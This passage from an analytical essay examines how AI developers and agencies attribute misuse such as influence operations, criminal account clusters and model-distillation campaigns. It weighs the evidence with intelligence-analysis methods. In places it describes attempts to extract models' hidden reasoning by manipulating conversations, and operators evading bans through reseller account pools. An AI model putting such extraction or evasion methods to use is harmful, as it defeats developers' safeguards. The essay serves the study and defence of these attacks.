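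Journalists and researchers could test these findings without OpenAI's help. *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes Susan Ariel Aaronson, a professor the institute listed as an expert, as saying she had no association with it. *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* (Brandt) reports that at least three current and former Council on Foreign Relations experts were on the list and had never heard of the institute. UNICEF denied being a partner. These checks show that the institute misrepresented itself, but not that anyone in Russia ran it.

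One of OpenAI's examples is weaker than it looks. The institute had credited an article on migration to Kate Howell, an Australian food scientist, and OpenAI took such errors as a sign that the institute wanted to obscure its sources. But one of the article's real authors is Kate Hooper, and a careless editor could have confused the two names. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the institute changed the name to Hooper after OpenAI's report appeared. The Jerusalem Post quotes the institute as saying that it keeps an open-access library of scholars' work "with full source attribution". That might explain why it copied articles, but not why it credited them to the wrong people.

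The institute also objected that outsiders citing its work does not prove cooperation, coordination or funding. That is true, but the ChatGPT users did more than share links. The institute's Substack account posted replies they had generated, so they either controlled the account or supplied its text. The institute might still have hired a marketing firm without knowing who would do the work. A few real people in Israel also seem to have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions, and OpenAI said it could not determine their relationship to the operators.

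Such people may not know whom they are working for. In October 2026, OpenAI described another Russian operation, which ran a research center in Latin America. OpenAI believes the local employees "had no idea" they were working for Russians and did their research in good faith (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*).

More evidence came from outside OpenAI's platform. Meta reviewed what OpenAI had shared and disrupted related activity on Facebook and Instagram. This support is partly independent, because Meta has its own records but started from OpenAI's lead. On October 22, several organizations published further investigations. CRC's *An Unsolicited Website Makeover* (2026) refers to a leaked proposal by the SDA, a Russian influence organization headed by Ilya Gambashidze, for an Israeli think tank. The proposal makes Russian control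 of the institute more plausible, but does not by itself establish that the institute resulted from it.

Public pages can also disappear. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Israeli “think tank” turns into a boxer-shorts parody* (2026) describes how hackers replaced the institute's rankings with pictures of Gambashidze in boxer shorts within hours of those reports. The original site took about a week to return, so investigators who had not saved copies would have had to wait.

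### Different tools, one operation?

In its September report, Anthropic said it had banned several clusters of accounts whose users it suspected of being affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group that steals data and threatens to publish it unless the victims pay. One French-speaking user had searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and access keys. Another suspected affiliate broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

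Anthropic acknowledged that the affiliates seemed disparate and had their own tools and working methods, but judged them part of "the same overall operation" because of their approaches and objectives. They all followed much the same sequence: collecting stolen credentials, testing them, using them to get further into a victim's systems, copying the data and trying to make money from it.

Different tools are poor evidence that criminals are working independently. A model can write new tools quickly, and affiliates of a criminal brand may share a name or a market but use different methods.

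A shared sequence of attack steps is poor evidence that accounts belong to the same campaign. Anthropic describes much of the sequence as the usual behavior of opportunistic criminals. It also found similar methods in a politically motivated hacker's campaign and a Russian espionage operation, and says its cyber cases were unconnected. Anyone can download public attack frameworks that automate many of the same steps.

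Claude itself could also be a source of resemblance, because two unrelated people who give the same model the same task may receive similar programs. Elsewhere in the report, Anthropic describes two Iranian surveillance units that shared no code or staff but independently used Claude to solve the same problems with a government system.

Stolen API keys, like resellers' accounts, can mislead investigators about which accounts belong to the same campaign. An API key is a code that lets software use a model and charges the use to a customer, so requests made with a stolen key appear under the rightful customer's name. A ShinyHunters affiliate used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organizations.

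Better evidence would be something private that unconnected criminals would be unlikely to share, such as a hidden store of stolen data or an account for collecting ransoms. Anthropic published server addresses, storage locations and Telegram groups as indicators of compromise, but did not explain whether more than one affiliate had used any of them. It may have unpublished evidence, but what it published is only enough to suspect that the users were affiliates, not to show that they followed a shared plan.

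Anthropic made a stronger argument in a case involving the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The users shared no account infrastructure and had no visible coordination, but they worked through one AI agent platform where every workspace followed the same playbook. One user had loaded the group's doctrine into the agent's memory for others to reuse, and at least four users worked for the group's official media. Several people are unlikely to share private instructions by coincidence. Anthropic considered central direction likely but could not verify how far it went.

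These shared files can also replace direct contact. Anthropic points out that people who produce material from a central set of instructions do not need to know one another. Investigators who looked only for messages between them could wrongly conclude that they were acting independently.

### What Google gains from other evidence

A company that sees only its own model's traffic cannot investigate an attack that used another company's model. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) combines records from Gemini, Google's model, with the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that investigates computer break-ins for the victims.

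With this wider view, Google found a program that criminals planned to use for mass break-ins through a previously unknown software flaw. Google did not believe the criminals had used Gemini, so it would not have found the plan in Gemini's logs. It examined the program and concluded with high confidence that an AI model had helped find and exploit the flaw. The code had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score.

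These features are good evidence that a model wrote the program, but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, since a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code. Google adds that models are good at spotting this kind of flaw, though human researchers find them too. The style of the code does not identify the criminals.

Malware can send requests to a model from an infected device. PROMPTSPY, a malicious Android program, contains a fixed prompt and the name of the Gemini model it sends requests to, so Google can search its records for that prompt. Without a copy of the malware, an investigator might see only odd requests about the layout of a phone screen.

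Victims' networks can show how attackers gained access. Mandiant investigated many break-ins after a criminal group tampered with popular software, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to several companies' models. The group stole cloud access keys from the affected systems. An AI developer might notice only that a customer's key was being used in unusual ways, but an investigator with access to the victim's network can find out when and how the key was stolen. Google also runs Gmail, which could show who received a phishing email and what else the sender sent, but the May report does not list Gmail among its sources.

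Evidence from several companies is especially useful when attackers pool accounts. Google found a group linked to China using software that combined Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts behind one access point, so each developer would have only part of the record. Google suggests that developers look for network traces of the pooling services.

Google saw people from Russia, Iran, China and Saudi Arabia use AI to produce political material, but had not found that material in circulation. OpenAI had less information than Google about victims and malware, but it could match its users' text to posts on X.

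### Which cases reach the public

Published cases are a biased sample of misuse because a developer publishes a case only after detecting the activity, concluding that it broke the developer's rules, and deciding that it is worth describing. Anthropic says its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel cases it has identified. OpenAI had published 61 operations in a little over two years by June 2026, but that count excludes leads it dropped and campaigns it missed.

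Operators who reveal details about themselves are easier to find and attribute than those who don't. The Iranian users in one of Anthropic's cases used VPNs and foreign phone numbers to conceal themselves, but repeatedly told Claude where they were and which institutions they worked for. A scam worker in Cambodia asked ChatGPT for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Published cases overrepresent such operators, so they make attribution look easier than it usually is.

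Anthropic builds new detectors from the behavior it has seen, which makes similar operations easier to catch but may do little to expose different ones. A team also can't use published cases to estimate how often a suspicious cluster of accounts turns out to be a campaign, because developers rarely publish clusters that proved innocent. A team that relied on those cases would be almost certain it had found an organized campaign before looking at any evidence.

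## How is a campaign to copy a model told apart from heavy ordinary use?

Some operators want only the model's answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, and developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Adversarial distillation is the unauthorized, large-scale collection of one model's outputs to train another. Distillers send requests and receive answers like any other customer, and they do the training later, on computers the developer can't see. Investigators therefore have to establish what the requests were for, as well as whether the accounts acted together and who was behind them.

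A single request rarely shows whether the sender is trying to copy a model. In February 2026, Anthropic published a prompt resembling many it had received from suspected distillers. Its instructions were to act as an expert data analyst and support conclusions with "complete and transparent reasoning", which any analyst could have written. Distillers also asked Claude to grade answers against a rubric, as a teacher marking essays or a company testing its own chatbot might.

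A campaign to copy a model can also resemble safety research. Anthropic's September report describes a laboratory that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different way to make Claude reveal the hidden reasoning it does before answering. Safety researchers do much the same when they test a model for weaknesses. But the laboratory then used the methods that worked to run a larger collection campaign, which a safety researcher would have no reason to do.

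### Signs that appear only in aggregate

According to Anthropic, a copying campaign stands out from ordinary use when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all targeting the same narrow skill. This is usually a skill that is expensive to develop, such as programming, using tools or reasoning through long tasks.

Ordinary customers also send repetitive requests, so repetition alone doesn't show that someone is copying a model. A furniture shop with 20,000 products might send the same template 20,000 times to get a description of each. But it would probably use one account in its own name, and the answers would be about its furniture. Someone copying a model needs a wide range of tasks that exercise the same skill, and often doesn't care about any particular answer.

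High volume alone doesn't establish that someone is copying a model. In June 2026, Anthropic accused operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba of generating 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts between April 22 and June 5. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic made the accusation in a letter to American lawmakers. A security executive quoted by CyberScoop concluded from the volume that "the goal was clearly replication". But the average is about 26 exchanges per account per day, which one programmer could easily produce, and a large company's total could also run into the millions. *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (eSecurity Planet, 2026) likewise says that heavy business use can produce some of the same signals.

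The main competing explanation is a reseller, whose unrelated customers share a pool of accounts.

| Sign | Large ordinary customer | Reseller with unrelated customers | Distillation campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template repeated thousands of times | Common, usually about the customer's own products or documents | Unlikely across most customers, unless the reseller adds its own text | Common, across varied tasks |
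| Focus on programming or reasoning | Common at software companies | Common, but for many unrelated projects | Common, on tasks useful for training |
| Traffic shared evenly among many accounts | Unusual | Expected | Expected when the operator has many accounts |
| New accounts replace banned ones | Unusual | Expected | Expected |
| Quick switch to each new model | Common | Common, because customers want the best model | Common |

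Only the first two signs do much to separate a distiller from a reseller, and both depend on the content of the requests.

### What Anthropic published in February

Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using the 24,000 fraudulent accounts and 16 million exchanges mentioned earlier. It attributed each campaign, with high confidence, to one of the laboratories. The published evidence that the accounts acted together is different from the evidence of which laboratory was behind them.

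| Laboratory | Exchanges | Evidence that the accounts acted together | Evidence of the company's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Synchronized traffic, identical patterns and shared payment methods | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Hundreds of fraudulent accounts of varied types, with no specific link between them published | Request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
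| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Nearly half the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release | Request metadata, infrastructure indicators and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

A reseller could explain most of the evidence of coordination in DeepSeek's campaign. It would pay for all its accounts the same way and spread requests evenly among them to avoid overloading any one. Once investigators know a reseller is involved, these links add little, as with the payment trait in the earlier odds calculation. DeepSeek's campaign was also by far the smallest, at about 1% of the total, so the case against it depends on what the requests asked for and who sent them.

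The evidence of who sent the requests is stronger. Unrelated users would be unlikely to send request metadata (the information that accompanies a request, apart from its text) that led to researchers at the same laboratory. But Anthropic did not publish the metadata or say how much of the traffic carried it. It could have come from a few researchers who privately bought access to Claude through a reseller for their own work. That explanation would be much less plausible if the metadata accompanied the repeated, narrowly targeted prompts.

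MiniMax's rapid switch is weak evidence of a campaign, because many developers follow new releases and changing models can be as simple as changing a name in a program's settings. The match with MiniMax's product plans is better evidence because an unrelated customer would have no reason to follow them, though AI companies release models so often that some matches will occur by chance. Anthropic detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training, so it could watch the traffic and then see what the company launched.

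In some cases, other companies had seen the same operators on their own platforms. Just Security also cites OpenAI's statement to a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had developed code to access American models. OpenAI's records are separate from Anthropic's, so the statement makes Anthropic's conclusion about DeepSeek more credible, but it doesn't show who used any particular Claude account.

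Anthropic also had an interest in the conclusion, because it competes with these laboratories and argued in the same post that distillation strengthens the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. This interest is a reason to want to see the records behind its claims, though it doesn't suggest the claims are false.

### Could resellers explain the clusters?

Resellers' customers in China include students and hobbyists as well as AI companies. Uren reports that these customers can pay 70% to 90% less than the official price. Resellers keep prices down by registering accounts in bulk to collect free credits and by splitting one subscription among several people. Some secretly substitute a cheaper model.

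The software also makes unrelated operators look alike. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes open-source relay tools that intercept requests and reroute them. Programmers had copied and modified two public collections of such code about 11,000 times. If two groups of accounts format their requests in the same unusual way, their operators may simply have downloaded the same program.

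Investigators can overstate a campaign by attributing whole accounts to it. Suppose a reseller spreads its customers' million requests evenly across 5,000 accounts. One laboratory sent 600,000 of them, all built on the same template, and students and programmers sent the rest. Every account then contains some of the laboratory's requests, so a developer that attributed whole accounts to the laboratory would overstate its traffic by 400,000 requests. Sorting individual requests would correct the traffic figure, but the number of accounts would still reflect the size of the reseller's business, not the laboratory's campaign.

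In September, Anthropic reported that Alibaba had used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. After Anthropic banned the first, which contained nearly 5,000 accounts, the traffic quickly moved to the second. Some of the accounts had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, two other Chinese companies, so a shared account was poor evidence that two requests came from the same laboratory.

The content of the requests would have been more useful. Anthropic found a fixed instruction in each request telling Claude to write out its reasoning before answering. A reseller can also add text to its customers' requests, so investigators would need to check whether the instruction appeared in unrelated customers' requests in the same pool. If it appeared only in requests about programming and other skills useful for training, it probably came from the laboratory.

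Investigators can also compare traffic from different sources. If the same list of tasks arrived through two unrelated resellers and a cloud platform, neither reseller's pooling of customers could explain the match, although a public list of test questions could. Investigators can also check what happens after an account is banned. A reseller's customers would return with a mixture of unfinished jobs, while a collection campaign would resume at the next item on its list.

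Anthropic's later estimate of Alibaba's traffic was higher, at more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026. This period overlaps with the one in the June letter, so the totals can't be added. The campaign may have expanded after June 5, or Anthropic may later have attributed more of the earlier traffic to it. At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts generated nearly 3 million exchanges a day, an average of up to about 860 each. That is heavy use even for a professional programmer, though automated agents can send requests all day.

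Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to help train three versions of its Qwen models and also used Claude to research training methods and internal infrastructure. Requests about a company's internal systems could be good evidence that the company sent them, but Anthropic did not say which records linked the traffic to Alibaba.

### When the distiller sends ordinary requests

Several other cases in the September report lack the clearest sign of distillation, because the requests came from real users with ordinary purposes. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if they came from its own Kimi model. Over ten days, it forwarded almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day, on whatever subjects the customers chose.

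Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them for training. Without that step, the forwarding would have been unauthorized use of Claude but not distillation. Anthropic attributes more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot's distillation. If that figure includes forwarded requests that Moonshot never saved, it overstates how much material Moonshot collected.

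According to Anthropic, DeepSeek did much the same but selected users who were working with certain programming tools. Anthropic counted 12.1 million exchanges over 14 days in July. Xiaomi saved its users' conversations with its own models and later replayed them through Claude, in more than 400,000 requests from over 1,500 accounts. Most of this traffic came as a free trial of a Xiaomi model was ending. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi may have offered the trial to gather material for distillation. The timing is consistent with that, but companies also run free trials to attract customers, and Xiaomi could have decided only later to use the conversations.

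In cases like these, investigators need to know what happens to the answers, and the suspect may reveal this by using the same model to process them. Zhipu, a Chinese laboratory known abroad as Z.ai, sent captured reasoning back to Claude to be cleaned up for training. Anthropic counted 770,609 of these exchanges over ten days. SenseTime, another Chinese company, used Claude to write its distillation software and to start and monitor training runs. An ordinary heavy user would not produce such records, however many requests it sent.

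SenseTime also bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. This removes any link between the account and the laboratory. A student could use a cheap reseller for homework, and the reseller could sell the conversation to a laboratory that never had an account. Anthropic could correctly classify the student as an ordinary user, and a competitor could still get Claude's answers.

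Anthropic's argument about a reseller allegedly owned by MiniMax, which it says set up the service through a shell company, is less convincing. Anthropic infers that the purpose was to collect training data, partly because the service offered only Anthropic and OpenAI models, not Chinese ones. But Chinese customers can buy Chinese models directly, so a reseller interested only in profit might offer the same selection. The hidden ownership is better evidence, though it also fits a company that wanted to profit from resale secretly.

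### OpenAI's partly attributed cluster

On September 30, 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an effort to extract hidden reasoning from its models. The operators manipulated conversations with the models so that protected reasoning appeared in a form they could read, without breaking the company's encryption or entering its databases.

OpenAI first saw a small amount of this activity in early July. On July 24 and 25, it observed 16,000 requests from more than 4,000 users that fit the same extraction pattern. By July 28, when it said it had fully disrupted the operation, it had identified a wider group of over 15,000 users. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI linked only a "core cluster" of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The company left open whether all the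 activity was related.

Users averaged about four requests each over the two days, so a limit on each account's volume would have caught nobody. OpenAI had to recognize the unusual method and then look for it across accounts. Ordinary customers would have had little reason to use this method, so its use is good evidence that users were trying to obtain hidden reasoning.

It is weaker evidence that they worked together, because more than one laboratory could have known how to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models. Anthropic reported that Moonshot and DeepSeek had used the same technique on Claude. According to Johnson, outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August. The Stack's *Stolen valor* quotes Joachim Schaeffer, who worked on a paper about such a weakness, as cautioning that there was "no proof" that laboratories had exploited it. He was referring to the researchers'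 own findings, not OpenAI's logs, but the paper shows that outsiders could discover this kind of weakness.

The 15,000 users could therefore have been one operator with many rented accounts, several laboratories, or a laboratory whose method other people had copied. OpenAI could try to tell these apart by comparing the accounts' tasks. An operator who divides a list of tasks among accounts has little reason to pay for the same task many times, whereas independent groups that started from the same public collection of tasks would repeat one another's work by accident. If the core cluster and the other accounts had clearly divided the tasks between them, that would be evidence of a common operator. Overlap would be less informative, because some distillers deliberately collect several answers to the same question.

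OpenAI calls the whole episode a coordinated campaign in its title, which is a stronger claim than its admission that the activity may not all be connected. If the other accounts belonged to unrelated groups, 15,000 users is not the size of any campaign.

News coverage simplified the claim further. In *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, Ruberry (2026) presented it as an allegation that Moonshot itself had used distillation on a wide scale. Johnson was more careful about the size of the cluster but described the people behind it both as "associated with" Moonshot and as working on its behalf. A former employee or a contractor with other clients could be associated with the company without acting for it.

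Johnson mainly criticizes OpenAI for publishing neither technical evidence nor reasoning for the link to Moonshot. OpenAI told him it was withholding further details for security reasons. Readers therefore can't tell whether it relied on staff accounts, payments, network data or something else. The partial attribution is still more informative than a claim about all 15,000 users, because it shows the limit of OpenAI's confidence. Anthropic's separate accusations make Moonshot's involvement more plausible, but they concern different accounts on another company's service.

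### The American advisory and China's reply

Three US agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, had already made a broader accusation on September 8 in their joint advisory on industrial-scale distillation (2026). They said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They also called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

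The agencies advised developers to watch for subscriptions with unusually high use, new accounts that immediately reach their limits, and traffic on the scale of a large business. A reseller that shares subscriptions and uses up free credits would produce all three signs, even if none of its customers was training a model. The agencies' advice to compare activity across developers, cloud platforms and resellers is more useful, because it could reveal a single collection job running through several of them.

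They also recommended subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that behavior-based rules could mistake a large customer or a benchmarking project for a distiller. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* adds that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way to know.

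The advisory is unusually specific about which models each company copied, but some details are hard to reconcile. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected data for its R1 and V3 models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of DeepSeek's sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. Moonshot's list includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download, so nobody needed a fraudulent account to use it. These entries are a reason to treat the lists with caution until the agencies publish their records, though they do not refute the main accusation.

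The advisory also relies partly on the companies' claims. SecureWorld notes that the advisory cites industry disclosures about proxy networks with tens of thousands of accounts. It also repeats Anthropic's February finding about MiniMax's switch to a new Claude model, so it should not count as separate confirmation of that switch.

The agencies' only statement about the government's role was that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld points out that they presented no direct evidence of state direction. A government could know about a common business practice without ordering it, so the advisory does not support calling the campaigns state-sponsored.

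China rejected the accusations the next day. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a commerce ministry spokesperson called them groundless and without legal basis, described distillation as a neutral and common technique, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The foreign ministry dismissed them as "unfounded accusations and smears", according to Stan's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026).

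Distillation is common, as both the commerce ministry and the American agencies said. The agencies objected to evading regional restrictions, disguising the source of requests and breaking the developers' terms of use. The ministry also said that American companies had distilled many Chinese models. It described China's open-source models as available to companies everywhere, so using them would not require fake accounts. Its reported reply did not address the alleged fake accounts or offer another explanation for the traffic.

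The accused companies could offer another explanation, for example by showing that a reseller had used their employees' names or that staff had bought access privately. None of the six answered The Next Web's requests for comment on the advisory. Moonshot also did not reply to CyberScoop before the site published a story in July about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model. Silence is poor evidence of guilt, since companies often avoid commenting on accusations that could lead to sanctions or lawsuits.

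## How much evidence does it take to act, publish or name someone?

OpenAI shut down the July extraction campaign two months before publicly linking part of it to people associated with Moonshot. It needed less evidence to block the accounts than to say whose they were. The standard of proof depends on what a developer plans to do about an incident, because different actions rely on different claims and do different damage if they are mistaken.

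| Action | What the evidence has to support | Cost of a mistake | Cost of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit an account | The account may be causing harm | A customer loses some service until somebody reviews the case | The harm continues |
| Ban a cluster | The accounts broke the rules and belong together | Innocent users lose access, perhaps including all of a reseller's customers | The operators have time to open more accounts |
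| Warn other companies | Particular traces belong to hostile activity | Other companies repeat the mistake on their own customers | The operators move to services that don't know about them |
| Name a country | The operators worked there, or for its government | A diplomatic dispute, and cover for the real culprit | Governments misjudge the threat |
| Name an organization | The organization ran or ordered the activity | Lost business or sanctions for an innocent organization | Clients and partners keep dealing with it |
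| Win in court | Every element of the legal claim, using evidence the other side can challenge | An innocent person loses money or liberty | Suspects leave and records disappear |

The rows are not ordered by how much evidence they require. American criminal courts require proof beyond a reasonable doubt, but in most civil cases a claim only has to be more likely true than false. A careful developer might want a higher probability than that before naming a company in a blog post.

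A team can set a rough threshold by comparing the harm of acting on a wrong suspicion with the harm of waiting on a right one. Let p be the probability that the suspicion is right, W the harm from acting if it is wrong, and D the harm from waiting if it is right. Acting is better when p × D is greater than (1 − p) × W, that is, when p is greater than W/(W + D). Suppose wrongly pausing some accounts does 1 unit of harm and leaving a real campaign alone does 9. The team should pause the accounts if the probability of a campaign is above 10%. If naming an innocent company does 19 units of harm and a delay in naming a guilty one does 1, the team should wait until it is 95% sure.

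Nobody can measure these harms precisely, and the formula leaves out the chance that waiting will produce better evidence. But it does explain why developers usually ban accounts before naming the operators. Once the accounts are banned, a delay in naming the operators does less harm, so the probability needed to name them goes up.

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) argues that governments decide for themselves when attribution is good enough to act on, and that the decision depends on the political stakes. Developers have similar freedom on their own platforms, and they can also publish without naming anyone. The paper describes two spying campaigns, Miniduke and Icefog, that disappeared after the security company Kaspersky exposed them in 2013 without identifying even a suspected country. But exposure didn't stop another campaign, NetTraveler, whose operators moved their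 servers to Hong Kong and carried on.

### Banning accounts without knowing who ran them

OpenAI's June 2025 report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* described a group of banned users who had been applying for remote technology jobs under invented identities. The core operators automated writing résumés to match job advertisements. Others, apparently contractors, completed applications and wrote messages asking about their pay. Users also asked how to make a company's laptop appear to be in the right country and how to keep it awake remotely.

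Asking a chatbot to invent careers for a series of personas, or to help recruit a stranger to receive a work laptop, is good evidence of deception wherever the user was, because an honest applicant would have little reason to do either. Asking it to improve a résumé or for software that keeps a laptop awake is weaker evidence, since many honest people want help with a résumé and a bored employee might want the software.

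OpenAI said it could not determine the locations or nationalities of the people behind the accounts. Their behavior was "consistent with" public descriptions of North Korean schemes to place IT workers in foreign companies, but fraudsters from any country could have read those descriptions and copied the method. Some indicators suggested that operators in Africa were posing as applicants, and the group was also recruiting people in North America to run laptops. So even if OpenAI had accurately located one account, it might have learned little about who was in charge.

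OpenAI shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. An employer can use a description of the fake résumés no matter who wrote them, but a payment company has more need to know whether the applicants were North Korean, because paying them could violate sanctions.

### What "likely" and "high confidence" mean

American intelligence agencies share a vocabulary for uncertainty, set by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, assigns a range of probabilities to each of seven terms.

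| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, including the quantity and quality of the sources and how well the analyst understands the topic. It is separate from probability, so a statistician can have high confidence that a fair coin has an even chance of landing heads. To prevent confusion, ODNI forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a probability term in the same sentence.

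Suppose two teams each estimate a 70% chance that a cluster is a campaign. One has complete logs and years of similar cases, while the other has a single anonymous tip. Both can call a campaign "likely", but only the first can have high confidence. The second team has more reason to wait, because the next record it finds could easily change its estimate.

The directive binds only the intelligence agencies, so a developer may not use words like "likely" in the same way. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that four of its ten cases "likely had a Chinese origin". On the directive's scale, "likely" would mean expecting only two or three of the four to be Chinese, but OpenAI may have meant something stronger.

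"Likely originated" is also a claim about place, which leaves open who ordered the operation. In one of the four cases, a user told ChatGPT that they worked for the Chinese Propaganda Department, but OpenAI said it had no independent evidence for this. The users also drafted a performance review of their operation, and the steps it described closely matched what the accounts did on social media. The review is strong evidence that they ran the accounts, but their employer could have been a contractor.

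"Linked to" is a weak claim, since the link could be a shared bank account or a single repost. In its summary, OpenAI mentions influence attempts "potentially linked with Russia and Iran", which would be hard to disprove. But in the same report it named a Philippine marketing company, Comm&Sense Inc, without any such qualification. It connected the company to accounts that produced thousands of short comments, most of them praising President Marcos or criticizing the vice-president.

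The evidence OpenAI published for that case includes sales pitches for the operation and some ordinary marketing material. Both suggest a public relations firm but would fit many such firms, so OpenAI probably relied on account records it kept private to identify this one. OpenAI referred to a "presumed current client" but did not name it. The pitches promoted the president's agenda, which is poor evidence that he or his staff ordered the work.

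A report can also drop a qualification partway through. In a September 2026 report, Anthropic introduced one group of criminals as "suspected to be affiliates" of ShinyHunters, then later in the report called them ShinyHunters affiliates. A journalist who quoted only the later passage would present a suspicion as a finding.

### When the evidence fits every explanation

*Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) sets out a method for comparing explanations. Heuer, a former CIA analyst, had noticed that people tend to choose the explanation they find most likely and then check whether the evidence supports it. The evidence often does, because it would support other explanations too. Dhami et al. (2019) describe his method as a defense against this confirmation bias.

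The chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* divides the comparison of explanations into eight steps. Analysts list the possible explanations, preferably with colleagues who think differently. They then list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They make a table showing whether each piece of evidence fits each explanation, and delete evidence that doesn't help them choose. Next, they try to reject explanations instead of confirming them. Finally, they check how far the result depends on a few items, report the likelihood of every explanation, and say which future events would change their minds.

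Suppose that a week after the furniture shop's chatbot insulted its customers, the AI developer finds thirty accounts writing fake one-star reviews of the shop. Several prompts name a rival shop as the client.

| Evidence | The rival ordered the reviews | Unconnected users wrote them | A reseller's customers wrote them | Somebody is framing the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviews use similar phrases | Fits | Fits, since one model wrote them all | Fits | Fits |
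| Most of the accounts use VPNs | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The reviews began after the insults made the news | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| One card paid for all thirty accounts | Fits | Does not fit | Fits | Fits |
| After the developer blocked an account, another continued its numbered list of reviews | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |
| Several prompts name the rival as the client | Fits | Does not fit | Does not fit | Fits |

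A team that suspected the rival from the start could count six pieces of evidence in favor of its theory. But the first three fit every explanation, so they don't help distinguish between them. Heuer compares such evidence to a fever, which shows a doctor that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. In his method, analysts can also fill the cells with probabilities and use them to calculate likelihood ratios.

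The last three pieces of evidence count against the idea that the users were unconnected, and two of those also count against the idea that they were a reseller's customers. But every piece of evidence fits someone framing the rival as well as it fits the rival being responsible. The developer can ban the thirty accounts in either case, because somebody was using them together to write fake reviews, but it has no good basis for accusing the rival.

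Heuer warns that people are poor at thinking of all possible explanations. This table leaves out the possibility that a freelance marketer wrote the reviews as a sample, hoping to win the rival as a client. That would fit every row, and the rival might never have heard of the marketer. An invoice paid by the rival or a prompt containing private details of the rival's plans would help separate these explanations.

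Heuer also distinguishes explanations that analysts have disproved from those that merely lack evidence. Deception often falls in the second group, because a competent deceiver leaves few signs. A lack of evidence that someone was framed is therefore a poor reason to rule it out, at least until somebody has looked for such evidence.

The table depends on the judgments people put in it. The team should check the unfinished list first, because it is much of the reason for rejecting the reseller explanation. If both accounts had been copying a public list, two strangers could have worked through it separately.

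### GTG-20006 and "consistent with public reporting"

Anthropic gives each group it tracks a number and the prefix GTG, for Generative Threat Group. In its September report, it headed the GTG-20006 case "Russian espionage", but called its attribution "consistent with public reporting" that linked the group to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

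In Heuer's method, evidence is consistent with an explanation if it doesn't contradict it. The details Anthropic published are stronger evidence than its wording suggests. The group scanned the email and remote-access systems of more than two dozen Ukrainian government organizations. It copied mailboxes from at least two makers of drone parts and spent several days studying a stolen drone vision system. It also broke into companies that run hotel WiFi to reach guests connected with Ukraine.

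An ordinary criminal would have had little use for most of this. But another government might have wanted the drone technology, and a private contractor could have done the work for Russia. One break-in fits crime as well as espionage, because the group took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African authority, and such records can be resold.

Anthropic also reported that one operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". Language is weak evidence of state backing. GTG-50020, another Russian-speaking group in the report, stole data from a company and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it.

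Rid and Buchanan describe how an investigator traced an online name to an organization. In 2014, Nathaniel Hartley of the security company CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the name "cpyy" to Chen Ping. He then found Chen's online photo albums, where details such as military hats and buildings led him to the Shanghai headquarters of a Chinese army unit. Anthropic published no comparable chain of evidence for JackPoterz.

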